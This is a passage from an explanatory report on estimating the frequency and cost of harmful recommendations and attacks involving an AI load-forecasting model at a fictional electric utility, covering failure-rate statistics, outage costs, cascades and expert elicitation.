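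If the label stays uncertain, the analyst can count the event as a fraction equal to its probability of being an attack. For the odd login in the earlier example, that probability is 17%, so the attack rate under the Jeffreys prior is 0.67 ÷ 4, or about 0.17 a year. The base rate behind the 17% must come from other cases, because otherwise the event would affect its own label.

### Pooling with other utilities

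A group of similar utilities can build up exposure much faster than a single utility can. Suppose nine others have used the same product for a total of 36 system-years and had six harmful recommendations, or 0.17 per system-year. Adding the fictional utility's three harmful recommendations in four years gives nine in 40 system-years, or 0.23 per system-year.

But simple pooling assumes that every utility has the same underlying rate. At 0.17 a year, the chance of three or more harmful recommendations in four years is only about 3%. The fictional utility may have been unlucky, may have worse meters, or may have staff who count more carefully. Because the other utilities have good records, using the pooled figure would hide a local fault.

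A compromise is to use the average from the other utilities but give it the weight of only two system-years. The prior is then Gamma(0.33, 2), and the estimated frequency is 3.33 ÷ 6, or 0.56 failures a year. Statisticians can estimate the right weight from how much the utilities differ, although ten utilities with nine failures between them would provide too little data to estimate it well.

Before sharing records, utilities need to agree on what counts as harmful and on how to treat failures with a common source. If a faulty update from the supplier causes five customers to get bad advice the same afternoon, the group has five failures with one cause. A formula that treats those failures as independent will produce too narrow an interval.

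### When a model update resets the exposure

Records for an old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose all three harmful recommendations happened in the first three years, the supplier then replaced the model, and the following year had none. This would not prove that the new version is better. If the rate had not changed, the chance that all three failures would fall in the first three years is (3/4)³, or 42%.

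The analyst could keep the full history, which gives 0.58 failures a year. Discarding the years before the update leaves one year with no failures, and adding the industry prior gives 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.17. Counting the old years at half weight gives (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ (2 + 1.5 + 1), or 0.44. Half weight is a judgement, but a reasonable one if the meters, data links and operators stayed the same while the model changed. Frozen readings would cause errors in the new version as easily as in the old one, so the analyst might keep the full history for that scenario and discard the years before the update for errors inside the model.

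Updates can also cause failures. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a case, published in 2023, in which a company made a scheduled quarterly update to its grid model. An error in translating the model caused the automatic control system to send invalid instructions to generators. No AI appears to have been involved, but a utility that retrains a forecasting model every quarter runs a similar risk four times a year. For that scenario, the number of updates measures exposure better than the number of years.

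Drift can also make four years of good forecasts weaker evidence about next winter than the formula implies, even if nobody has changed the model.

### Failures that nobody counted

Most errors in the count are likely to be omissions. Operators who refuse a bad recommendation have little reason to write it up, and a transfer that overloads a transformer for ten minutes may go unrecorded.

If the utility notices about 60% of harmful recommendations, its four years of operation count as 2.4 years of complete observation. The estimate becomes 3.5 ÷ (2 + 2.4), or 0.80 a year, with an interval from about 0.25 to 1.60. The 60% figure is a guess unless someone checks how many harmful recommendations the utility misses.

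Checking a random sample can leave many harmful recommendations undetected. If an analyst re-examines 150 randomly chosen recommendations that nobody had flagged and finds no harmful ones, up to 2% of the unflagged recommendations could still be harmful, by the same reasoning as for zero attacks. That is about 30 in four years. It would be far better to have software recalculate all 1,500 from the measured loads, as the analyst did by hand for the refused transfer. The recalculation needs readings from a source that faults in the model's data can't affect, such as the meters' memory.

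Under-reporting is probably worse for attacks, since intruders try to hide and a successful attack may cause a failure that looks accidental. If the utility would recognise only half of attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit after four years with none recorded would be 1.5 attacks a year, not 0.75. By contrast, a new monitoring tool may double the number of reported failures in its first year even if the system has not changed. The analyst should record the date of any change in monitoring and treat the periods before and after separately.

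### Attackers who adapt

Attackers respond to defences, whereas a meter doesn't fail more often because the utility has repaired the one next to it. If the utility closes off a supplier's stolen account, an intruder may try another supplier, and the number of past attacks through the first is weak evidence about the second. Attackers can also wait for a heatwave, when a bad transfer does the most damage. This breaks the assumption of a constant rate, and the rate of attacks and the size of their consequences may rise together.

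Attacks are also not independent. In December 2025, attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar sites in one day. Spreading those attacks evenly over the years would give a sensible average but badly underestimate the worst day. If ten utilities are each attacked once every ten years at random, neighbours can usually send crews and spare equipment, but if a single campaign hits all ten, none of them has crews to spare. It is better to count campaigns and separately estimate how many sites each one reaches.

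Blocked login attempts are plentiful, but they may be a poor substitute for the missing attacks because most come from automated scans of the whole internet. A thousand of them may be less informative than one intrusion by someone who knows which readings feed the forecast.

For accidental and operational causes, the gamma-Poisson estimate is a sound default as long as the analyst measures exposure accurately. For attacks, the utility should use its own count to check other estimates. An estimate of two successful attacks a year would be hard to reconcile with four years in which the utility recorded none. Even if it recognised only half of them, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. Estimates of one attack every five years and one every twenty would both fit easily, so the utility can't use its records to choose between them.

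## Estimating consequences for a particular network

To interpret a rate of 0.125 outages a year, the analyst needs to know what one outage would do. That depends on the network, because the same bad recommendation might do no damage at a lightly loaded substation but cut off a hospital elsewhere.

### From bad advice to customer-hours

The analyst follows the failure through the network step by step, and each step needs its own local data.

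| Step | What the analyst needs to know | Local data |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the AI operates equipment or only advises | Control permissions and operating procedures |
| Equipment | What the action overloads or disconnects | Network model; load by hour and season |
| Protection | What disconnects automatically, and at what limit | Relay settings and test records |
| Manual fallback | Whether staff can restore supply without the AI | Results of drills; crew rosters |
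| Customers | Who loses supply | Connection records; list of critical customers |
| Duration | How long repairs and switching take | Past restoration times; spare parts and delivery times |
| Cost | What the interruption costs those customers | Billing records; surveys |

At the fictional utility, 20,000 customers without power for three hours lose 60,000 customer-hours. At 0.125 outages a year, the expected loss is 7,500 customer-hours a year, or an average of 1.5 minutes for each of the utility's 300,000 customers. The uncertainty in the frequency gives a range of about 1,800 to 18,000 customer-hours a year.

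The expected loss depends heavily on the AI's authority. The rate of 0.125 includes the chance that an operator accepts the bad advice. If the model operated the switches itself, all of the expected 0.58 harmful recommendations a year could become outages, and the expected loss would rise to about 35,000 customer-hours.

Harm can rise sharply when a slightly larger AI error pushes the load past a protection limit. If the load at substation B had peaked at 59 MW instead of 61 MW, the relay would not have acted and no customer would have noticed, although an evening above the 55 MW limit would still have aged the transformer. The analyst should therefore run the network model at several loads on either side of each protection limit.

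### Variation around the average

The three-hour outage is only one possible outcome of the evening. The shares below are invented, but a real utility could estimate them from its switching logs, drills and relay tests.

| What happens | Share of outages | Customer-hours lost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a mild day, neighbouring substations have room and everyone is back within 1 hour | 60% | 20,000 | 1,500 |
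| On a hot evening, restoration takes 3 hours | 27% | 60,000 | 2,025 |
| Staff suspend the model, are out of practice at planning transfers without it, and need 9 hours | 11% | 180,000 | 2,475 |
| The relay fails and the transformer burns out; 8,000 customers return after 3 hours and 12,000 after 48 | 2% | 600,000 | 1,500 |

The average loss is still 60,000 customer-hours per outage, or 7,500 a year. The most common kind of outage causes a third of the average loss, while the two worst kinds make up 13% of outages and 53% of the expected loss. The outage with the burnt-out transformer would happen about once in 400 years.

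The utility can also use the breakdown to compare remedies. If regular practice cut the nine hours to three, it would save 1,650 customer-hours a year. The device suggested earlier, which disconnects only the 8,000 transferred customers, would save 3,600 across the first three rows. A spare transformer would not reduce the figures in those rows but would shorten the worst outage.

The analyst should record safety effects separately from customer-hours because they often have thresholds. A home ventilator with a four-hour battery can keep a patient safe through a three-hour outage but not a nine-hour one. Customer-hours are also a poor measure when a water utility's AI recommends the wrong chemical dose, since customers still have running water. In that case, the analyst should record the number of people exposed, the dose and the time until staff can warn them.

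### Putting a price on an interruption

Many US utilities estimate outage costs with the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a free online tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes the current version, 2.2, which uses surveys of 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organisations. Households said whether they would pay a stated price to avoid a particular outage, and the researchers estimated the average value from the share who agreed at each price. Businesses estimated their own losses.

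| Length of outage | Average cost to a household | Average cost to a business |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $548 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $3,571 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $7,708 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $13,878 |

Linear interpolation between the two-hour and eight-hour figures gives a cost of about $13.50 per household and $4,260 per business for a three-hour outage. If 8% of substation B's customers are businesses, as in the surveyed areas, the outage costs 18,400 households about $250,000 and 1,600 businesses about $6.8 million. The total is about $7.1 million per outage, or $880,000 a year at 0.125 outages a year.

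Businesses bear over 95% of that cost, so the estimate depends heavily on which businesses are connected. For a 24-hour outage, Larsen and colleagues estimate a cost of $1,460 for a business at the 5th percentile of electricity use and $41,525 for one at the 95th. Business costs are lower when an outage starts in the evening or at night, so $7.1 million is probably too high for an outage that starts at 7 p.m.

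Cost also rises more slowly than customer-hours as an outage lengthens. A five-minute interruption at substation B would cause less than 3% of the customer-hours of the three-hour outage but about 13% of the cost. A utility that multiplied customer-hours by a fixed price would underestimate the cost of short interruptions.

Analysts should be careful about applying these averages to a different region. The original calculator relied on surveys from 1989 to 2012, mainly from the West Coast and the Southeast. The new surveys cover more of the country, but the researchers have left the analysis of regional differences for the next phase. When they added customers in California and Missouri and revised the model, the estimated average cost of a two-hour business outage rose 19% after inflation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*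 reports business costs per outage of over $4,000 in every state and as much as $12,802. Only 7.5% of households and 4% of businesses contacted gave usable answers, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

A utility can correct for some of this by entering its own customers' electricity use, industries and incomes into the calculator. It can also interview its ten or twenty largest customers, who may account for much of the total.

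The calculator does not cover outages longer than 24 hours, so it can't estimate the cost of the outage caused by the burnt-out transformer. It also doesn't account for how many other customers are without power. If one shop closes, its customers can go to another, but not if the whole city is without power. In the surveys, most households said they would temporarily move elsewhere during an outage of more than a day, and most businesses said they would shut down. Researchers at Berkeley Lab estimate the cost of such outages by using survey answers to calibrate a model of the regional economy and then simulating the disruption. T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025) describes the laboratory's work on long outages, including its Power Outage Economics Tool.

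### Heavy tails

The fictional utility's four years of records probably don't include its worst outages. If a blackout happens once in 50 years on average, a four-year record has a 92% chance of missing it.

This matters more because the missing events may be much larger than the recorded ones. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) uses 6 to 17 years of outage records from each of five US utilities. For one utility, it defines large events as the costliest tenth. The worst event in 11 years cost almost 1,500 times the minimum cost for that group.

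They found that the costs of large events roughly follow a power law:

P(C > c) = (c ÷ c₀)^(−α)

Here C is the cost of a large event, c₀ is the threshold and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large events. If α is 1, events ten times as costly are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of costs adds the same amount to the total. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one below it, and the average is infinite. The five utilities had α values from 0.73 to 1.47.

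Real blackouts have a maximum size, which *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) sets at the equivalent of every customer losing power for a month. Even with this limit, for four of the five utilities, estimating the average size of a large event took at least 100 times as much data as estimating the average of its logarithm. If two years of records were enough for the logarithm, the plain average would need 200 years. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the tail. With another plausible curve, the factor fell to 38 for one utility and to 4 for the most urban one.

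The logarithmic average can show whether large outages are getting worse, but a utility can't convert it directly into an expected cost per year. For planning, it is more useful to report how often losses exceed each of several thresholds, as on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

Researchers have also found heavy tails in blackouts on high-voltage networks. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* estimated a tail index (α) of 1 for North America and concluded that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that the average blackout size is finite, and that blackouts have heavy tails because city sizes do, with the largest city in the area that loses power determining the size of the blackout. Whether the average is finite matters little to a utility with a short record. Even if it is finite, with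 α between 1 and 2, blackout sizes vary too much for a few years of data to give a reliable estimate of the average.

The overload at substation B can affect at most 20,000 customers, the number who depend on its transformer. The heavy tail matters for an AI failure that spreads to other equipment or happens during a storm, when crews are already busy.

### Simulating a cascade

In a cascade, one failure pushes load onto neighbouring equipment, which then fails as well. For instance, if B loses its transformer, an operator might move B's customers to substation C and overload that too.

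A utility can't rely on past records to prepare for a new kind of cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, so a list of earlier European blackouts would not have included one driven by excess voltage. According to Digital Substation, the Iberian outage cut off all 25,638 MW of Spain's load and 5,900 MW of Portugal's, and restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

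Simulation can partly fill this gap. In a simple version, the analyst removes a line or transformer from a network model, recalculates the flows, disconnects any overloaded equipment, and repeats until nothing else fails. The analyst then adds up the lost load. Many simulators make some of the disconnections random, because real equipment doesn't always fail at exactly its rated limit. On a small test grid, *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) found that the harm depended strongly on both the first outage and the path the cascade then took. The analyst therefore needs more than one run for each starting failure.

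A simulator can also replay past bad weather under different assumptions. *A Resilience Evaluation Framework for Electric Distribution Systems* (2026) does this for local networks, varying grid layout, equipment fragility and repair speed. The fictional utility could run a similar stress test using its hottest week on record, with the forecasting model suspended, half the usual crews and no spare transformer. The test would show how bad the outcome would be, but the analyst would still have to estimate how likely that combination of conditions is.

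Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2016), in a review for an engineering working group, describe two ways to check these simulations against real blackouts. The first is to reproduce a particular event. Engineers reproduced the August 1996 blackout, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America, but only after substantially changing their equipment models. A simulator tuned to match one blackout may still predict others incorrectly.

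The second is to compare the statistics of many simulated blackouts with those of real ones. The OPA simulator reproduced the sizes of past blackouts in the western grid and the way line failures spread reasonably well. Bialek and colleagues say that a good match doesn't prove a simulator right, but that a simulator that can't produce a heavy tail is not valid for long cascades.

Simulators tend to predict the start of a cascade more reliably than its later stages. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) compared a fast screening method with detailed simulations of 185 disturbances. The fast method correctly predicted the first additional generator to disconnect in all 55 dangerous cases. It also wrongly predicted 264 disconnections, 258 of them in later stages. Since the comparison was with another simulation, both could be wrong about a real grid.

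*Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) explains that public records don't identify which lines failed, so outside researchers have trouble making better checks of a model's predictions. A utility has that information for its own network. It can simulate several past outages that it did not use to set up the model, and compare both the predicted number of customers without power and the predicted restoration times with what happened.

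### One model at many sites

Utilities that use the same AI model may all fail at once. No public case of this appears to exist, but a shared design has caused a similar problem in data centres.

On 22 July 2026, a line failed in Northern Virginia and the grid's protection correctly disconnected it. Data centres then disconnected themselves from the grid, removing 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect another 1,099 MW, according to PJM. The American Public Power Association reported that a single line fault in 2024 had led to a loss of about 1,500 MW of demand that grid operators had not anticipated. A commentary in Power Magazine argues that the data centres' equipment reacted in the same way at the same time because companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, and that no individual setting was wrong.

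A faulty update to a shared forecasting model could have a similar effect if it reached every utility that uses it on the morning of a heatwave. Suppose ten utilities use the model, and each has 0.125 outages a year like the one at substation B. Together they expect 1.25 outages and 75,000 lost customer-hours a year. If 10% of each utility's outages come from a shared cause that affects all ten (reliability engineers call this share the beta factor), 200,000 customers would lose power on the same evening about once in 80 years.

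The expected loss is still 75,000 customer-hours a year if every outage lasts three hours. But in a shared outage, as in a campaign of attacks, none of the utilities would have crews to lend. If the shared outage lasted nine hours, the loss would be 1.8 million customer-hours, and the expected loss would rise to 90,000 a year. The same problem can arise inside one utility if the model gives bad advice at several neighbouring substations, because each relies on the others for spare capacity.

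The 10% is a guess, and a utility has little data to improve it. The utility can at least find out which other sites run the same version, when they receive updates, and whether they depend on the same cloud service. It can also insist on testing each update at one substation before using it elsewhere. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* similarly advises owners of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, to understand and approve every software change.

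Using different suppliers reduces the risk of a simultaneous failure, but it means more systems to maintain and less shared experience with each one. It may also provide less protection than it seems, because two suppliers can use the same weather forecast or build their assistants on the same language model.

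## Expert judgement where records are thin

The fictional utility has recorded no attacks on its forecasting model, but it still needs an estimate of how often one might succeed. Analysts have to get such estimates from people who know the systems. Experts can be confidently wrong, so their answers deserve much more trust if someone has tested their judgement.

### Diagnosing a faulty floodgate sensor

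If a water-level sensor on a Dutch floodgate gives wrong readings, the gate may close and delay cargo ships, or open and cause a flood. Chockalingam and colleagues (2021) built a model to help operators decide whether an attack or a technical failure caused the wrong readings. When they looked for incident data, experts in the Dutch water sector told them that there had been few or no attacks and that reports of technical failures were too sensitive to share. They therefore based all the model's probabilities on people's estimates.

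The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join related variables and each variable has a table of probabilities. It has three layers:

- **Contributory factors:** eight conditions that may exist before anything goes wrong. Five of them point towards an attack, such as easy physical access to the sensor, and three point towards a technical failure, such as poor maintenance.
- **The problem:** a single variable for the main cause of the wrong readings, either "intentional attack" or "accidental technical failure".
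- **Observations:** nine things an operator can check afterwards, such as whether the sensor reads correctly once someone has cleaned it.

A focus group of five people and nine usable questionnaires supplied the factors and observations. Five of the nine respondents worked in security, two in safety and two in both. Their answers produced 14 contributory factors, each either present or absent, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Grouping similar factors reduced them to eight, with 256 combinations, which was still too many to ask about. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues argue in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks* (2023) that experts give more reliable answers when asked fewer questions.

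A formula called the DeMorgan model reduced the 256 probabilities to nine:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)…(1 − v₅)] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

Each v from v₁ to v₅ is the probability of an attack if only that attack-related factor is present, and v₀ covers unlisted factors. Each d is the probability that a fault-related factor makes the cause a technical failure. Absent factors drop out of the formula. Accidental failure is the default because failures are more common than attacks. When no attack-related factors are present, only v₀ raises the probability of an attack.

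Ten experts from the Dutch water sector, five in another focus group and five by questionnaire, then estimated the probabilities. The researchers averaged their answers with equal weights. For a sensor with all five attack-related weaknesses, the published figures include these:

| Fault-related factors present | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| Poor maintenance, no shielding against electrical interference, exposed location | 0.02 |
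| No shielding, exposed location | 0.09 |
| No shielding | 0.38 |
| None | 0.97 |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with a sector that has seen few or no attacks. It is high partly because of how the formula combines the ratings. If an expert were unsure about all five weaknesses and rated each at 50%, the result would still be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. Easy access to a sensor makes an attack possible but is weak evidence that one took place, and the same is true of the poor password security at Oldsmar.

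Checks made after the problem appears are better evidence. Chockalingam's doctoral thesis gives an example with a smaller network and made-up inputs. Physical access control is weak and nobody verifies the sensor's data, but maintenance is good. With v₀ = 0.15 and values of 0.50 and 0.25 for the two weaknesses, the formula gives the probability of an attack as 1 − 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75, or 0.68. The operator then finds abnormalities at other locations, and recalibrating the sensor doesn't help. These two findings raise the probability to 0.97, which implies that together they are about 17 times as likely under an attack as under a failure. If the sensor had also been poorly maintained, with d = 0.85, the same findings would have raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.66.

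In the 2021 study, one clue to an attack is that a second sensor also gives wrong levels. This clue is weaker than it looks, because both sensors may have the same calibration error.

Five experts reviewed the diagram and asked for no changes, but nobody has tested the probabilities. The researchers had no incident data, no working floodgate to try the model on and no suitable Dutch test rig. They say it is still unclear how much confidence an operator should have in the answer. The experts' estimates were fairly close for most of the variables whose spread the researchers published. However, the experts had all been told that the threat level was "substantial", and a shared briefing can lead people to agree on a wrong estimate.

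The network also has no category for operational causes. Poor maintenance counts towards an accidental failure, although a utility following the rules given earlier would often classify it as operational. Another utility could reuse the diagram, but the researchers say it would need its own probabilities.

Even if its numbers are doubtful, the diagram is useful as a list of checks. According to the thesis, operators who notice a problem like this tend to assume from the start that the cause is a technical failure. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant made a similar assumption when they blamed a contractor.

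### Asking several people separately

In an open meeting, the first estimate given, or the most senior person's, can pull everyone else's towards it. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, reduces this effect. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

Researchers who study AI risk often use a modified version of the Delphi method called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. For each quantity, experts privately give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They discuss one another's answers and reasons, then answer again in private. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends asking for all four to reduce overconfidence.

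Suppose the fictional utility asks three experts how many times a year an intruder will successfully falsify the data behind its forecasts. Their estimates are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5. The average is 0.19, or about once every five years, and most of it comes from the third expert. The median is 0.05, or once every 20 years. The utility's four years of records are too few to show which rate is more accurate, so it needs another reason to trust one expert more than another.

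### Testing the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" for weighting experts' judgements. Experts answer the questions that matter and also a set of calibration questions from their own field, for which the analyst has the true values. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* explains how the calibration answers determine each expert's weight. For calibration, the fictional utility could ask how many hours its meter links were down last year, or how many times suppliers logged in at night in March.

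Experts usually answer with a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. If an expert's ranges contain 8 of 10 true values, that is acceptable, because even a perfectly calibrated expert would miss two or more about 26% of the time. If they contain only 4 of 10, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests.

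Cooke's method also gives credit for narrow ranges, because a range from zero to a million contains almost everything. It multiplies the accuracy and narrowness scores to get each expert's weight. If the three experts at the utility earned weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the estimate would fall from 0.19 to 0.08 attacks a year, or about one every 12 years. The third expert's estimate of 0.5 attacks a year could still be right, because at that rate the utility would have a 14% chance of going four years without an attack.

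The method has a long record in professional use. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which is a strong argument against relying on one consultant. They also found, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those studies. But this result was "in-sample", meaning that they used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the outcome, which favours the method. A proper test would compare the forecasts with what later happened, and this is rarely possible.

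Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of combining experts' judgements with a plain average of their middle estimates. Combining the experts' full ranges improved predictions by 58% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights. A utility that has no time to write the calibration questions needed for performance weights can therefore still do better than a plain average by asking experts for ranges and weighting them equally.

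Calibration questions are less helpful for rare attacks. An engineer can learn how often meter links fail from hundreds of failures, but may know no more than anyone else about how often a skilled intruder would target this utility. Expert estimates are most trustworthy for things experts see often and get feedback on, such as frozen readings or restoration times. For an event none of them has seen, a structured method mainly helps by producing a range wide enough to reflect their uncertainty.

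### Estimates of AI-enabled cyberattacks

If AI makes attackers more effective, a utility should expect more attacks on its own AI systems. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect. For each of nine scenarios, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They linked these estimates to AI capability, measured by the hardest task an AI system could solve in a standard test of hacking skill. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried the approach on a single factor.

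The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in two rounds. The panel considered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five levels of capability, even this one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. The disagreement also grew as the AI tasks got harder. Errors in these estimates compound because the factors are multiplied together. If 20 groups each attack a utility 0.1 times a year and succeed 5% of the time, the utility should expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the number of groups and the number of attempts could each be wrong by a factor of three, the expected number could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.9.

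For the other eight scenarios, including infrastructure disruption, the estimates of AI's effect came from simulated experts. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each one, and a human expert then checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human panel's, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more certain. All five were simulated by one model with the same training, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

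The models showed a higher risk with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date, since they assume a system that could solve only 55% of the tasks in one of the two tests.

Informal interviews can help a team find missing scenarios. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like and what worried them most, and several pointed to utilities. The answers can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would happen, because people who are asked about their worst fear will describe a bad case whether or not it is likely.

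### A $100 billion attack on the US grid

In July 2026 the research organisation GovAI published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which considers an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. Nothing close to this has happened, so the analysis has to combine records with judgement.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
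| $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week | A calculation that depends on an estimated cost per person |
| That is about 10,000 times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid | The historical record, combined with the first estimate |
| An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and keep it going | Technical analysis |
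| The main obstacle is the capacity to coordinate many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets | Judgement informed by that analysis |
| States that may already have this capacity hold back for fear of retaliation or escalation | Judgement about intentions |
| A $10 billion attack would be easier | Judgement |

The first step implies a cost of about $140 per person per day. In a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, reported by Fortune (2015), hackers cut power to 93 million people for about four days at a cost of $243 billion, or about $650 per person per day. At that rate, an attacker could cause $100 billion of damage by cutting power to about 22 million people for a week. This would still be over 2,000 times the disruption of any recorded attack, so the general conclusion holds even if the cost estimate is far off, although the attacker would probably need fewer targets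 at the higher rate.

The step about coordination is harder to check, because no one is known to have attempted such an attack. It may also go out of date soonest, because AI agents that can run many tasks at once might supply some of the coordination an attacker lacks, but they can't change how many transformers the attacker has to damage.

GovAI argues that an AI system able to give less skilled attackers this capacity would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. It concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions aimed at that scenario alone, and that $10 billion attacks may give more useful thresholds. This advice concerns which AI capabilities should prompt action, and it doesn't mean that the grid is safe from smaller attacks. To falsify the readings for substation B, an intruder would need one stolen password and some knowledge of the forecasting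 system, but no coordination.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI analysis, starts from two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017. It estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours. The worst case is ten times the largest recorded event, compared with 10,000 times for the grid attack, so the estimate relies far less on judgement.

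### Scores that hide the range

Many organisations enter estimates like these in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. Staff give each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiply the two. Suppose the fictional utility defines the middle scores like this:

| Score | Frequency per year | Customer-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
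| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 million |

The outage at substation B has a frequency of 0.125 a year and interrupts supply for 60,000 customer-hours, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12. An intruder who falsifies readings at several substations might interrupt supply for 150,000 customer-hours. The experts estimate the frequency of that attack at 0.08 a year, so it also scores 12 (3 × 4).

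The outage and the attack both score 12, but the attack's score is mostly guesswork, and readers can't see that from the matrix. The frequency of the outage comes mostly from counts and drills and has a range of 0.03 to 0.30, which would give a score of 9 or 12. If the experts' range for the attack runs from 0.005 to 0.5 a year, its score could be 8, 12 or 16.

Wide scoring bands can put scenarios in the wrong order. A failure that happens 0.12 times a year and interrupts 15,000 customer-hours of supply scores 12, while one that happens 0.09 times a year and interrupts 90,000 scores only 9, even though its expected loss is 4.5 times as large. Multiplying the scores can also make a rare, severe failure look equivalent to a frequent, minor one, a problem Kaplan and Garrick warned about.

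Defenders of risk matrices reply that the tool is meant to help a group set priorities, and that few groups would finish if every scenario needed a probability distribution. This defence has some merit. Operators, engineers and finance staff can fill in a matrix together in an afternoon, and if two of them put the same scenario in different cells, they can discuss why. Wide bands are also good enough when one scenario is hundreds of times worse than another. Murray and colleagues disagree, arguing that experts can pinpoint where they differ only if they publish numbers.

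A utility can use a matrix for a first sort of scenarios if each score stands for a stated range and staff keep the estimates behind it. It should not add the scores to get a total risk, or use them to choose between scenarios that score similarly.

### What to write down with each estimate

An estimate is hard to correct later if nobody knows what question it answered. For the intruder scenario, the fictional utility's record might look like this:

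| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact question | How many times a year will an intruder successfully falsify load data that the forecasting model uses? |
| Assumptions | Present model version and supplier accounts; no wider campaign against utilities |
| Estimate and range | 0.08 a year; plausible range 0.005 to 0.5, with 80% confidence |
| Experts | One control-room engineer and two security specialists |
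| Individual answers | 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5, with each expert's own range, before and after discussion |
| Reasons | The third expert expects attackers to reuse passwords stolen from suppliers |
| Test results and weights | Scores on ten calibration questions; weights of 50%, 40% and 10% |
| Review | After a confirmed intrusion, a change of supplier or 12 months |

Staff are most likely to drop the individual answers from the record, since the average looks like the result. An average of 0.08 attacks a year could come from three experts who all said 0.08, or from a panel in which one person expected an attack every two years and had a specific reason, such as a suspected leak of suppliers' passwords. In the second case, the utility may learn more from checking whether the passwords have leaked than from another round of estimates. It can then use the revised figure as the prior for its attack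 rate and update it as its own records grow.

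## What the analysis cannot say about who was responsible

Mobile operators, security companies and intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence needed to attribute an attack, and experts can disagree about what it shows. After attackers sabotaged about 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, experienced analysts pointed to two different Russian groups.

### Five separate claims

A headline such as "State hackers used AI to sabotage the grid" makes several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

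| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The failure was deliberate | Forged readings; commands that no engineer had a reason to give | Nothing here identifies the person |
| Several acts share one actor | The same program, server or stolen account at several sites | Two groups may share a tool or a way in |
| The actor is a known group | Overlap with the servers, code and habits of earlier attacks | Another group may be copying those habits |
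| A state directed it | Intercepted orders, payments, testimony from insiders | The group may have acted on its own |
| The attackers used AI tools | An AI provider's account records; prompts on a seized computer | A programmer may write in a style that looks machine-made |

Confidence should fall as claims are combined. If an analyst is 70% sure that a group carried out an attack, and 90% sure that a state directed the group if it did, the analyst should be 63% sure that the group carried out the attack under state direction.

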